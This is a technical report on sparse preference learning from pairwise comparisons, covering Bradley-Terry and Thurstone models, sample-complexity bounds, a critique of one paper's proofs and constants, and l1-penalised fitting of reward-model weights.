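# Sparse preference models: how many comparisons they save, and when the assumption holds

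## Learning preferences from comparisons, and what a sparse parameter is

Preference learning estimates what people value from the choices they make. The data are usually comparisons, each recording two options and which one a person, or an AI system standing in for a person, preferred. Market researchers ask consumers to choose between products, chess ratings are calculated from game results, and AI developers pay annotators to pick the better of two language model responses.

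Comparisons cost money, and the description of an option may now include thousands of numerical features. Estimating the influence of every feature takes a number of comparisons proportional to the number of features. Sparse preference models assume that only a few features affect the choice. If k of the d features matter, the required number of comparisons in theory grows with k log(d/k) instead of d. Whether this saving is real depends on exactly what the model assumes, so we start with a single choice.

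### From features to a choice probability

*Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) motivates the idea with the example of a buyer choosing between two smartphones. Suppose four features describe each phone: its price in hundreds of euros, its camera quality from 0 to 10, its interface quality from 0 to 10, and whether the maker assembles it in the buyer's country (1 if yes, 0 if no). With invented numbers, phone A is (7, 9, 7, 0) and phone B is (5, 5, 6, 1).

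The preference parameter, written θ, holds one weight per feature. For this buyer let it be (−0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0). The utility of a phone (machine-learning papers usually say "reward") is the weighted sum of its features, which gives 2.2 for A and 1.3 for B, a gap of 0.9. The same gap comes out of the feature difference, the features of A minus those of B, which is z = (2, 4, 1, −1):

θ · z = (−0.5)(2) + (0.4)(4) + (0.3)(1) + (0)(−1) = 0.9

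A linear model uses only the differences between the two options' features. Other things equal, it treats a choice between phones at 700 and 500 euros exactly like a choice between phones at 1,200 and 1,000 euros. If real buyers treat these choices differently, the analyst has to redefine the features, for instance by taking the logarithm of the price.

A perfectly consistent buyer would take A every time. Real ones waver, and the random utility model therefore turns the gap into a probability:

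P(A preferred to B) = F(θ · z / σ)

Here σ is the noise level and F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. It satisfies F(t) = 1 − F(−t), so relabelling the two phones swaps their probabilities. The Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic curve, F(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). With σ = 1, a gap of 0.9 in A's favour means A is chosen with probability 0.71.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces this model to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in the 1920s. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. The original form has no features. Each player i has a positive strength π_i and beats player j with probability π_i/(π_i + π_j). The logarithm of a player's strength is their utility.

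The psychologist Louis Thurstone had already developed a similar model in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). An observer who judges the same two handwriting specimens on several occasions does not always give the same answer. Thurstone therefore supposed that the perceived excellence of each specimen is normally distributed around a typical value, and that the observer reports whichever seems better at that moment. In the simplest version, his Case V, all specimens fluctuate equally. F is then the cumulative normal curve, and if the noise on the utility gap has standard deviation 1, the buyer chooses phone A with probability 0.82.

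The probabilities 0.71 and 0.82 differ mostly because the two models scale their noise differently. Standard logistic noise has a standard deviation of about 1.81, and Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation gives 0.69. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two fitted models are usually very similar in practice. Analysts choose Bradley-Terry mostly for convenience, and the choice makes little difference to the theory of sparsity.

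The meaning of the probability is less settled. Thurstone first used it to describe one observer over many occasions. In work on language models, the noise more often represents disagreement between people. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, state the assumption that each annotator judges deterministically, with a personal bias towards each response, and that the randomness comes from which annotator is drawn. If the biases follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, their differences follow a logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley-Terry model. So 0.71 may mean that one buyer chooses A on 71 occasions out of 100, or that 71 buyers out of 100 always choose A. Under the second reading, θ describes a population, and its weights may not match those of any member. Thurstone thought it was safe to extend the model from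 one judge to a group only if the group was not split by prejudices for or against particular elements of a specimen.

Both models also assume that a single scale of utility exists. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) give rock-paper-scissors as a counterexample in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. When preferences are circular like this, no assignment of scores can reproduce them.

### Noise, and what one answer is worth

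Suppose the gap stays at 0.9 and the noise level changes. At σ = 0.5 the buyer takes phone A 86 per cent of the time, and at σ = 3 only 57 per cent, which is close to chance. With more noise, more comparisons are needed to average it out. But some noise is useful, because how often A loses indicates the size of the gap. With no noise, A would win every time whether the gap were 0.9 or 9, and repeating the question would never reveal its size.

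We cannot estimate σ and θ separately from choices alone, because doubling both leaves every choice probability unchanged. Theorists therefore treat σ as known, while practitioners set it to 1, so the weights they fit are estimates of θ/σ. Dividing by σ doesn't affect sparsity, because it doesn't change which weights are zero.

The answer to a two-way question carries at most one bit of information, and it carries a full bit only when both answers were equally likely beforehand. Even then, much of the bit may be noise. Suppose an analyst considers two hypotheses about θ equally likely, one giving the buyer a 0.71 probability of choosing phone A and the other 0.29. The analyst then expects either answer with equal probability, so the answer carries one bit. But someone who knew which hypothesis was true would still face 0.87 bits of uncertainty about the buyer's choice, so the answer provides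 only about 0.13 bits about θ. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) proved that ratings and comparisons have errors that shrink at the same rate, up to a constant factor, even though a numerical rating of each phone looks far more informative.

### Fitting the weights

Given n comparisons, write each feature difference z_i as the chosen option minus the rejected one. The standard estimate of θ maximises the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to all the choices together:

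ℓ(θ) = Σ log F(θ · z_i / σ), summed over i = 1, …, n

The comparison adds log 0.71 = −0.34 to the sum if the buyer takes phone A, and log 0.29 = −1.24 if the buyer takes B. To increase ℓ, an algorithm moves the weights a little along each z_i, in proportion to the probability that the current weights gave to the choice *not* made, so choices that the weights already predict well hardly change them. For both the logistic and the normal curve, ℓ is concave, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a local maximum that is lower than the global one.

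With the logistic curve, this is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with feature differences as the inputs. Sun and colleagues credit the version with features to A. Springall, in 1973, and note that its weights on features let it score an option that nobody has yet compared with anything. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) applies logistic regression to votes from Compar:IA, a French site on which users choose between the responses of two language models. The inputs are differences in presentation features, such as length and formatting, and the regression also includes one coefficient for each model. The study standardises the differences, so that each weight refers to a difference of one standard deviation. Without a step like this, the size of a weight depends on the units. For example, the buyer's −0.5 for price would be −0.005 if the price were in single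 euros.

The regression has no intercept, the constant that logistic regression normally includes. A constant added to the utility of every option cancels when one utility is subtracted from the other, and so does any feature that both options share. An intercept would give one of two identical phones a better than even chance of being chosen because it came first. Order does sometimes affect choices, however, and *Selection of LLM Fine-Tuning Data based on Orthogonal Rules* (2024) describes the intercept as an adjustment for it, like the adjustment for home advantage in sport. An analyst who suspects that annotators favour the response on the left can add an intercept for the same reason.

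### Sparse parameters and two kinds of error

The support of θ is the set of features whose weights are not zero. For the smartphone buyer, it contains price, camera and interface. A parameter is k-sparse if its support has at most k members, and k is called the sparsity level. This buyer's θ is 3-sparse with d = 4, so only one of its four weights is zero. Small weights still count as nonzero, so a buyer who cares very slightly about each of a thousand features does not have a sparse parameter.

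An estimate of θ can be wrong in two ways that need not go together. The prediction error is the average squared error in the utility gaps over the comparisons collected. The parameter error is the squared distance between the estimated and the true weights. What links them is the Gram matrix,

G = (1/n) Σ z_i z_iᵀ

a d-by-d table in which each entry is the average product of the differences in two features. If e is the vector of errors in the weights, the parameter error is eᵀe and the prediction error is eᵀGe. Errors along a direction that the collected pairs never vary therefore cost nothing in prediction.

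If every phone in a shop with a camera one point better than another's also has an interface one point better, choices between those phones cannot distinguish the true weights (−0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0) from (−0.5, 0.7, 0, 0), because both give the same utility gaps. The second vector has zero prediction error on these phones, but its parameter error is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 and its support wrongly omits the interface. The difference affects predictions for a new phone that has the same price as an old one, a camera four points better and an interface four points worse. The true weights give the new phone a 60 per cent chance of being chosen over the old one, while the estimated weights give it a 94 per cent chance.

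Prediction error is thus the relevant measure when future comparisons will resemble those already collected, and Shah and colleagues link it to predicting new outcomes. Parameter error matters to anyone who wants to know which features drive the choice, or who will use the weights on unfamiliar options. It matters for language models because developers train them to produce responses with high estimated reward, which pushes them toward unusual responses. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove that choices can remain poor even as the maximum likelihood estimate's prediction error shrinks. In cases they construct, always picking the response with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected true reward, however many comparisons there are. A cautious variant, which lowers the estimated reward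 of responses that the data barely cover, avoids this loss if the data cover the best responses well enough.

### A reward model with 2,048 features

A reward model scores the responses of a language model. To build one, Yao and colleagues start from Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta with about a billion parameters, and remove its final layer, which predicts the next word. The remaining network turns each prompt and response into 2,048 numbers, called features, so d = 2,048. A new final layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get the reward. In the simplest version, training adjusts only these 2,048 weights and leaves the rest of the network frozen. This is the smartphone problem with more columns, since the reward is linear in the features and all the non-linearity is in how the network computes them. Developers often train the whole network instead,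 which changes the features while the weights are being fitted. Most of the theory ignores this complication.

Unlike price or camera quality, these features have no names. Sparsity here is a hypothesis, since nobody designed the features so that human preferences would depend on only a few of them. If 100 of the weights were nonzero, the parameter would be 100-sparse, and its support would contain just under 5 per cent of the features.

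With 800 comparisons, the Gram matrix leaves at least 2,048 − 800 = 1,248 independent directions in which θ can move without changing any predicted gap. Unless the feature differences are linearly dependent, some θ also ranks every chosen response above the rejected one. Scaling that θ up keeps raising the likelihood, so no finite θ maximizes it. Theorists prevent this by capping the length of θ, but the cap does not determine which of the many remaining candidates is right.

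Sparsity greatly reduces the number of possible answers. Two different 100-sparse vectors differ in at most 200 places, so if every set of 200 columns in the table of feature differences is linearly independent, no two such vectors give the same gaps on all 800 comparisons. Yao and colleagues point out that features drawn at random from a continuous distribution meet such a condition with probability 1. The right answer is then unique in principle, but finding it from noisy choices is harder. The usual tool is an l1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the absolute weights and sets many of them to zero.

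### Other things that go by the name "sparse"

The literature on comparisons uses "sparse" to describe the data at least as often as the parameter. A comparison graph has a dot for every option and a line between any two that someone has compared, and it is sparse if most of the possible lines are missing. Fang and colleagues note that, without features, the graph must at least be connected for an overall ranking to exist. Sun and colleagues contrast a public leaderboard, where 130 language models took part in over 26,000 contests each on average, with the usual data for reward models, where N responses appear in only N/2 comparisons, each response once. The second graph consists of separate pairs, and learning is possible because all the pairs share one θ. Either the graph or the parameter can be sparse without the other being sparse. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional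 covariate-assisted ranking*, deal with both kinds of sparsity in one model of horse races, in which few of the recorded conditions have nonzero weights while every horse has its own unrestricted ability.

Sparse autoencoders are networks that rewrite a language model's internal activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. These sparse feature vectors don't guarantee a sparse preference parameter. Each response might activate 50 of 16,000 features, but the parameter could still have 16,000 nonzero weights because different responses activate different features.

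In reinforcement learning, a sparse reward is one that is rarely given, such as a single point at the end of a won game. A reward model with a k-sparse parameter, however, will normally give every response a nonzero score.

Finally, engineers also call an update sparse when it changes only a small share of a network's weights. Training the last layer of the Llama model is sparse in this sense, even if all 2,048 trained numbers end up nonzero, because about a billion others stay frozen.

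## Working out how many comparisons are needed

A developer about to train the last layer of the reward model with 2,048 features wants to know how many comparisons to buy. Theoretical results address a slightly different question, which is how fast the prediction error falls as n grows and how d and k affect it. They give a minimax rate, which is the smallest worst-case error that any estimator can guarantee, as a function of n, d and k, ignoring constant factors. Proving such a rate requires an upper bound, which shows that a particular estimator achieves the rate for every allowed θ, and a lower bound, which shows that no estimator can beat it for all of them.

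### The rates with and without sparsity

Without sparsity, the rate for prediction error is d/n. Shah and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds at this rate for options without features, where each option has its own utility and d is the number of options. Each feature difference then has one +1, one −1 and zeros elsewhere. The maximum likelihood estimate has an expected error of at most a constant times σ²d/n, and once n is large enough, no estimator can guarantee an expected error below a smaller constant times σ²d/n. Zhu and colleagues extended the upper bound to arbitrary feature vectors. If the Gram matrix is invertible, the error is at most a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/n, with probability at least 1 − δ. For the lower bound, they refer to the argument for options without features.

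The numerator contains d because noise in the answers pulls the fitted θ away from the truth in d independent directions, and each direction adds an error of order σ²/n. Parameter error can be much larger. For utilities without features, Shah and colleagues show that it is at least of order σ²d²/n, since each comparison involves only two of the d options.

For a k-sparse θ, Yao and colleagues give the rate k log(d/k)/n. All logarithms in this report are natural. The numerators for the reward model are as follows.

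| k | k log(d/k) | 2,048 divided by this | k log(d/k) + k | 2,048 divided by this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 93 | 22 | 113 | 18 |
| 100 | 302 | 6.8 | 402 | 5.1 |
| 500 | 705 | 2.9 | 1,205 | 1.7 |

The error is some constant times the numerator, divided by n, so the numerators alone don't give the number of comparisons needed. If the constants with and without sparsity were equal, a dense model would need 6.8 times as many comparisons as a 100-sparse one to reach the same error.

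The table includes a second version of the formula because the first, k log(d/k), peaks at k = d/e (about 753) and then falls to zero at k = d, although a model with more nonzero weights can't be easier to learn. The theorems avoid this problem by limiting k. The upper bound requires k ≤ d/2, and the lower bound requires k ≤ d/8 (256 here) when the Gram matrix has full rank, so only the upper bound covers k = 500. The second version, k log(d/k) + k, rises steadily until it equals d at k = d. The two versions differ little for small k, but at k = 500 the second reduces the apparent saving from a factor of 2.9 to 1.7.

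### Where the logarithm comes from

The upper bound uses the best k-feature fit. For every set of k features, this estimator fits the weights by maximum likelihood, with all other weights at zero and the length of θ capped at some B. It then keeps the set whose fit has the highest likelihood. With k = 100 there are about 10^172 sets to try, so this is a theoretical benchmark, and in practice people use an l1 penalty instead.

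Call the winning fit θ̂ and let e = θ̂ − θ be its vector of errors. Write Q for the average negative log-likelihood, −ℓ/n. The true support is among the sets in the search, so the winner fits the data at least as well as the truth does:

Q(θ̂) ≤ Q(θ)

A good fit does not by itself mean that θ̂ is close to θ, because Q might be nearly flat. Here the shape of F matters. Let L be the largest possible length of a feature difference. No utility gap can then exceed BL, and within that range the second derivative of −log F stays above some positive number, which Yao and colleagues write as 2γ. Q therefore rises at least as fast as a parabola around θ:

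Q(θ̂) ≥ Q(θ) + ∇Q(θ) · e + (γ/σ²) eᵀGe

Together the two inequalities give

eᵀGe ≤ (σ²/γ) |∇Q(θ) · e|

The left-hand side is the prediction error. It can be large only if Q is steep in the direction of e at the true parameter.

That slope comes entirely from chance. It equals −(1/nσ) Σ v_i z_i, where v_i measures how surprising the i-th answer was and z_i is the difference between the first option and the second, whichever won. In the Bradley-Terry model, for the buyer who chooses phone A with probability 0.71, v_i is 0.29 if the buyer takes A and −0.71 if the buyer takes B, so its expected value is zero. For any finite n the surprises do not cancel exactly, and part of what remains ends up in the estimated preferences.

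How much of the noise can it absorb? The error vector e has at most 2k nonzero entries, k from the fitted support and k from the true one. Changing the weights of 2k features can move the n predicted gaps only within a 2k-dimensional subspace, so the rest of the noise has no effect. If P is the projection onto that subspace and v is the list of surprises, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

eᵀGe ≤ (σ²/(γ²n)) |Pv|²

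Each surprise has size at most some bound ω, so the expected value of |Pv|² is at most 2kω². If someone had chosen the 2k features before seeing the answers, the error would therefore be of order 2k/n. This is the dense rate with 2k in place of d, without a logarithmic factor.

But the search picks its features after seeing the answers, and among 10^172 sets some will match the noise by accident. A union bound deals with this: the chance that at least one set goes badly wrong is at most the sum of the chances for each. For a single set, the chance that |Pv|²/ω² exceeds 2k + 2√(2kt) + 2t is at most e^(−t). There are at most (ed/k)^k sets, where this e is the number 2.718. Taking t = k log(d/k) + k + log(1/δ) therefore keeps the total chance of failure below δ. Some rounding up then yields Theorem 3.2 of Yao and colleagues. With probability at least 1 − δ,

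eᵀGe ≤ 24 (ω²σ²/γ²) × (k log(d/k) + log(1/δ))/n

The logarithm comes from searching for the support. In the example with k = 100, estimating the weights contributes 2k = 200 and the search contributes about 400. A dense fit uses every feature, so it needs no search and d/n has no logarithm.

### Why no estimator can do much better

The lower bound treats estimation as a guessing game. Suppose θ is one of M candidates, all equally likely and some minimum distance apart. An analyst who could always estimate θ to within half that distance could always name the right candidate. Fano's inequality limits how often this is possible:

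probability of a wrong guess ≥ 1 − (I + log 2)/log M

Here I is the information the n answers give about which candidate is true. If I is a small fraction of log M, most guesses are wrong, so the estimate must often be off by at least half the minimum distance between candidates.

The rate follows from the number of candidates, M, and the information in the answers. Among vectors with exactly k ones and d − k zeros, we can choose at least exp((k/8) log(1 + d/2k)) that all differ from one another in at least k/2 places. With k = 100 and d = 2,048, this is more than ten trillion. If the squared distance between two candidates, measured as prediction error, is at most r², then n answers carry at most nζr²/σ² of information, where ζ is a constant that depends on F. The candidates stay hard to tell apart until nr² is of the same order as log M, which is of order k log(d/k). So r² must be of order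 k log(d/k)/n.

This is the plan of Theorem 3.1 of Yao and colleagues. For k up to an eighth of the rank of G and n large enough, it puts the worst-case expected error at no less than

C (σ²/ζ) × k log(1 + rank(G)/2k)/n

The printed proof has a gap, however. It needs candidates whose distances are right when measured through G, and it constructs them by rotating and rescaling the vectors of zeros and ones along the eigenvectors of G, but the rotation destroys their sparsity. Suppose camera and interface differences are equally large and positively correlated across pairs of phones. The eigenvectors of G are then "both higher" and "one higher, the other lower". A vector with one nonzero entry in these coordinates becomes a θ with equal-sized weights on camera and interface, so it has two nonzero weights instead of one. With 2,048 correlated features, a vector with 100 nonzero entries typically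 becomes a θ with 2,048 nonzero weights.

Such candidates lie outside the class the theorem covers. An estimator restricted to k-sparse θ rules them out, so the difficulty of telling them apart does not limit it. The proof is valid if G is diagonal, meaning that the feature differences are uncorrelated over the collected comparisons, and for a few other special designs. A language model's features are unlikely to meet that condition.

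The separate argument for k ≤ 6 also contains a miscount. It uses vectors with a single entry of +1 or −1, and there are 2 × rank(G) of these, not 2^rank(G). For the reward model, that means 4,096 instead of 2^2048. The mistake is harmless because the logarithm of the correct number is still large enough to give a bound of the same order.

The usual repair for the rotation, which Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2011) used for linear regression, is to leave the candidates sparse in the original features and make an assumption about G. Suppose that for every vector u with at most 2k nonzero entries, uᵀGu lies between a·uᵀu and b·uᵀu, with a > 0. Distances measured through G then agree with ordinary distances up to the factor b/a. Take multiples of the original vectors of zeros and ones as candidates and apply Fano's inequality as before. For k from 7 to d/8, the worst-case expected error is at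 least

(a/b) × (σ²/(2048ζ)) × k log(1 + d/2k)/n

provided n is large enough that the candidates are no longer than B. So the sparse rate is optimal if a/b stays away from zero. If some small groups of features are nearly interchangeable, a is close to zero and the bound becomes very weak. That makes sense, because confusing such features adds almost nothing to the prediction error.

### What the constants allow

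The rate says nothing about absolute numbers until we insert the constants. The lower bound depends on

ζ = max F′(t)² / [F(BL/σ)(1 − F(BL/σ))], with the maximum over t from 0 to BL/σ

Yao and colleagues evaluate the constants at B = L = σ = 1. No gap then exceeds 1, and in the Bradley-Terry model no option wins with a probability above 0.73. Their definitions give γ = 0.098 and ω = 0.73, which match the printed values. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4, so the formula for ζ gives 0.0625/0.197 = 0.32, but the printed value is 1.99. The printed ζ for Thurstone's model, 1.19, is correct. Since the lower bound divides by ζ, the wrong value makes that bound about six times too weak. The error doesn't affect the upper bound.

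With these values, ω²σ²/γ² is 55.3. For k = 100 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, Theorem 3.2 therefore guarantees a prediction error of at most 405,000/n. Setting all weights to zero, without using any data, gives an error of at most 1, because no gap exceeds 1. The guarantee improves on this only beyond 405,000 comparisons. Guaranteeing a squared error of 0.01, or typical errors of 0.1 in the utility gaps, takes 40 million comparisons.

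The lower bound is just as loose. The printed proof gives C = 1/1024 (the standard form of Fano's inequality would give half that), so with uncorrelated features the worst-case error is at least 0.74/n. This bound applies only when n exceeds about 24,000, and at that point it guarantees only that the worst-case error is at least 0.00003. The upper bound is more than half a million times the lower bound.

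The theorem doesn't establish that sparsity helps at d = 2,048. The same proof works for the dense estimate, which needs no union bound because there is only one set of d features. The next table compares the guarantees for the sparse and dense estimates. Multiplying an entry by 55.3/n gives a bound on the prediction error that holds with 95 per cent probability.

| Model | Theorem 3.2 as printed | Same proof without the final rounding |
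|---|---|---|
| 20-sparse | 2,294 | 407 |
| 100-sparse | 7,319 | 1,579 |
| 500-sparse | 16,992 | 5,614 |
| dense | – | 2,211 |

As printed, the guarantee for a 20-sparse model is slightly worse than the one for a dense model. Without the rounding, the proof supports reducing the number of comparisons by a factor of 5.4 at k = 20 and 1.4 at k = 100, with no reduction at k = 500. These figures are still ratios of two upper bounds, and the true savings may be larger.

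Classical large-sample theory gives more realistic numbers. If all choice probabilities lie between 0.27 and 0.73 and n is much larger than d, the expected prediction error of ordinary logistic regression is between 4d/n and 5.1d/n. For the dense reward model, an error of 0.01 then requires between 820,000 and 1.04 million comparisons, compared with 12 million under the proof's dense bound. If the right 100 features were known in advance, between 40,000 and 51,000 would be enough. An estimator that has to find those features itself should need more than that, but how much more depends on constants that the theorem does not specify.

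The theorem can be used to estimate the ratio by which the required number of comparisons changes as the problem changes. If the number of features doubles from 2,048 to 4,096 and k stays at 100, k log(d/k) rises from 302 to 371, so the sparse model needs about 23 per cent more comparisons for the same guarantee. A dense model needs twice as many as before. A developer could use such ratios to extrapolate from a pilot study, but the formula alone does not give the total number of comparisons needed.

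### How the scale of the features changes the saving

The theorems treat B and L, the caps on the lengths of θ and of the feature differences, as fixed numbers. This assumption matters because, if both lengths are bounded, a dense estimate already has a guarantee that doesn't depend on d.

The derivation starts from the curvature inequality, which holds for any estimate that fits at least as well as the truth and respects the cap on length:

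eᵀGe ≤ (σ²/γ) |∇Q(θ) · e|

This time, skip the projection and simply multiply the lengths of the two vectors. Both θ̂ and θ have length at most B, so e has length at most 2B. The slope ∇Q(θ) is an average of n independent vectors with mean zero, each no longer than ωL/σ. Averaging shrinks random vectors like random numbers, so the expected length of the slope is at most ωL/(σ√n). Hence

expected eᵀGe ≤ 2σωBL/(γ√n)

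With B = L = σ = 1, this is 14.9/√n whether there are 2,048 features or two million, because a short vector cannot be large in many directions. If a vector of length 1 has 2,048 feature differences of equal size, each is only 0.022, so an error in any one weight hardly changes the gap.

The dense estimate therefore has two guarantees, which are d/n and BL/√n if we ignore constant factors and set σ = 1. The second is smaller when n is below (d/BL)². Sparsity has to improve on the smaller of the two.

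Suppose first that BL = 1. The dense guarantee of d/n is better than the dense guarantee of 1/√n only above 2,048², or about 4.2 million, comparisons. For k = 100, the sparse guarantee of 302/n is better than 1/√n once n exceeds 302², about 91,000. Between 91,000 and 4.2 million comparisons, the advantage of sparsity grows as √n/302. Above 4.2 million, it stays at its maximum, the factor of 6.8 from the first table. The absolute gap is widest near 365,000 comparisons, where the dense guarantee is 0.0017 and the sparse guarantee is 0.0008. Below 91,000, the rates show no saving from sparsity, but the best k-feature fit also satisfies the 1/√n bound, so its guarantee is no worse than the dense one.

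Standardising the features, so that each feature difference has a mean square of 1, changes these numbers. A vector of 2,048 such differences has a length of about 45. If θ still has length 1, then BL is about 45, and (d/BL)² falls from 4.2 million to 2,048. The full factor of 6.8 now applies as soon as n exceeds d. If the features are also uncorrelated, setting all weights to zero gives an error of 1. The sparse rate falls below 1 at about 302 comparisons, and the dense rate at 2,048. Between those two counts, ignoring constants, only the sparse model has a guarantee better than the error from zero weights. Guarantees for the l1 penalty require every feature difference to have a mean square of at least 1/2, so they assume features on roughly this scale.

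The saving is largest once the number of comparisons, n, exceeds (dσ/BL)², where BL/σ is the largest possible gap in units of the noise. Reaching this threshold takes more comparisons when all choices are close to even than when the gaps can be large.

Large gaps are hard to estimate, however, because choices that are almost certain give little information about the size of a gap. Shah and colleagues show that the minimax error is infinite if the utilities have no cap. The constant in Zhu and colleagues' bound contains the factor (2 + e^s + e^(−s))², where s is the largest feature length times the largest length of θ. This factor is 26 at s = 1, about 22,600 at s = 5 and almost 500 million at s = 10. At BL = 45, γ in Theorem 3.2 is about 10^(−20), which makes the guarantee useless.

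This explosion is partly an artefact of the proofs, which assume that every gap could be as large as the cap. With standardised, uncorrelated features and a θ of length 1, the typical gap is about 1 whatever d is, because the contributions of different features mostly cancel. An analysis can avoid the problem by using the distribution of the gaps instead of their maximum, and two neighbouring fields already had analyses of this kind.

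### Earlier results on one-bit measurements

Compressed sensing is the study of recovering a sparse vector θ from far fewer than d measurements of the form z_i · θ. In one-bit compressed sensing, the analyst sees only the sign of each measurement, which is what a perfectly consistent buyer reveals by choosing between two phones. Plan and Vershynin (2012), in *Robust 1-bit compressed sensing and sparse logistic regression*, treated noisy signs and logistic regression as one problem and gave a guarantee for both.

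Their estimator first adds up the feature differences, chosen minus rejected, over all comparisons. If the feature differences are independent standard Gaussian vectors, this sum points in the direction of θ on average. The estimator then picks the vector most closely aligned with the sum among those that have length at most 1 and whose absolute weights sum to at most √k. The second condition allows all k-sparse vectors of length 1, as well as approximately sparse vectors with many small weights. The method doesn't use F, so it works whether the noise is logistic, Gaussian or something else, as long as choices are positively correlated with utility gaps.

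The guarantee requires on the order of k log(2d/k)/ε² comparisons for a squared error of ε in the direction of θ. With k = 100, the numerator is 371. The guarantee holds even if random errors reverse almost half of the answers. If each answer agrees with the true utilities with probability p, the number of comparisons required is proportional to 1/(p − 1/2)². Annotators who are right 60 per cent of the time must therefore provide 16 times as many comparisons as annotators who are right 90 per cent of the time. Plan and Vershynin also find that, for these approximately sparse vectors and with Gaussian noise, the error is within a constant factor of the minimax error for full numerical measurements. Reducing each measurement to its sign therefore loses little accuracy, as Shah and colleagues later found for comparisons and ratings.

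In some respects this is weaker than the result for preference learning. The number of comparisons needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so dividing the target error by ten takes 100 times as many comparisons instead of ten times as many. The method doesn't recover the length of θ, so the estimate can rank options but can't give choice probabilities. The feature differences also have to be Gaussian. They can be correlated, but this multiplies the number of comparisons needed by the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix.

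The Gaussian condition cannot simply be dropped. Plan and Vershynin note that for some discrete features, recovery from noiseless signs is impossible with any number of measurements. Suppose the two phones in every pair differ by exactly one point on camera quality and one point on interface quality, in either direction. Without noise, buyers with weights (1, 0) and (1, 0.5) would make identical choices, because both would always choose the phone with the better camera. Noise would make them distinguishable, because the second buyer would more often choose the phone with the worse camera when it had the better interface. Guarantees that cover discrete features therefore need to limit the size of the gaps so that enough noise remains, and a cap on the length of θ does this.

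In return, the Gaussian result needs no such cap. As θ gets longer, choices become more consistent and the guarantee for its direction doesn't get worse, whereas the constant in Theorem 3.2 grows rapidly.

A theorem by Negahban and colleagues is a still closer precedent, and Plan and Vershynin describe it as the most directly comparable to theirs. It covers logistic regression with an l1 penalty when the features are independent and rarely take extreme values, and θ is k-sparse with length at most 1. On the order of k log(d)/ε comparisons are then enough for a squared parameter error of ε. This result has the faster 1/ε dependence, recovers the length of θ as well as its direction, and applies to an estimator that people can compute. Its logarithmic factor is slightly worse. For k = 100, k log d is 762, compared with 302 for k log(d/k).

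Yao and colleagues' claim to be "the first to theoretically investigate sparsity in preference learning" is true only in a narrow sense. Fitting a linear preference model is a form of binary regression, so theorems about sparse binary regression apply to it directly whenever the feature differences meet the theorems' conditions. By 2012, those theorems had established that the required number of comparisons grows roughly with k times a logarithm of d. Yao and colleagues cite neither of the two results just described.

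The paper adds Theorem 3.2, which has the sharper factor log(d/k) and holds for any fixed collection of comparisons in which every set of up to 2k features is linearly independent. The theorem doesn't assume that the features are random or uncorrelated, so it suits the reward model, whose features are far from independent Gaussian variables. However, this generality depends on an estimator that nobody can run.

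## Fitting a sparse preference model

The best k-feature fit achieves the minimax rate, but finding it requires fitting a separate logistic regression for every set of k features. With 2,048 features, there are about 2.1 million pairs, 1.4 billion sets of three, and 10^172 sets of 100. Fitting all the sets of 100 would take 10^163 seconds at a billion fits per second, so an exhaustive search is possible only for very small k.

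### Replacing the search with a penalty

The usual substitute is a single fit that minimises

Q(θ) + β‖θ‖₁

Here Q is the average negative log-likelihood, ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and β sets the strength of the l1 penalty. In linear regression this estimator is called the lasso. The analyst doesn't need to know k, and the penalty keeps the problem convex.

The penalty produces exact zeros because it has a kink at zero. Moving a weight from zero to a small value ε adds βε to the penalty and lowers Q by about ε times the slope of Q in that direction. If the slope is smaller than β, the move increases the sum of Q and the penalty, so the weight stays at zero. A squared penalty (ridge regression) adds only βε² for the same move, which is negligible for small ε, so it shrinks weights but almost never sets one to exactly zero.

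The same reasoning gives the largest penalty worth trying. When all weights are zero, the Bradley-Terry model assigns every choice a probability of 1/2. With σ = 1, the slope for each feature is then half the average feature difference, rejected minus chosen. If β exceeds the largest of these slopes in absolute value, the fit keeps no features.

### The procedure, with one step worked out

The analyst first scales the features, because the penalty grows with the size of a weight, which depends on the feature's units. If price were measured in single euros, the smartphone buyer's weight for price would be so small that the penalty would barely shrink it. Dividing each feature by the root mean square of its differences over the collected pairs puts all features on the same scale. The analyst should not centre the differences, because a difference of zero has to mean even odds.

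The analyst then forms the feature differences and minimises the penalised likelihood. Proximal gradient descent alternates between a gradient descent step on Q, with step size η, and soft thresholding, which moves each weight towards zero by ηβ and sets it to zero if it would cross. For the Bradley-Terry model with σ = 1, a safe η is 4 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix.

Suppose the four phone features are standardised and uncorrelated, so that η = 4, and let β = 0.05. Over the collected pairs, the chosen phone differs from the rejected one by an average of (−0.40, 0.36, 0.20, 0.03) in price, camera, interface and place of assembly. Starting from zero weights, one step looks like this:

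| | Price | Camera | Interface | Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of Q | 0.20 | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.015 |
| Weight after the downhill move | −0.80 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Weight after soft thresholding by 0.20 | −0.60 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0 |

The step removes the place of assembly, but it also takes 0.20 off the three weights that matter. The algorithm recomputes the slopes at the new weights and repeats the step until the weights stop changing. At the solution, the slope of Q has size β for every nonzero weight and at most β for every zero weight, so convergence is easy to check.

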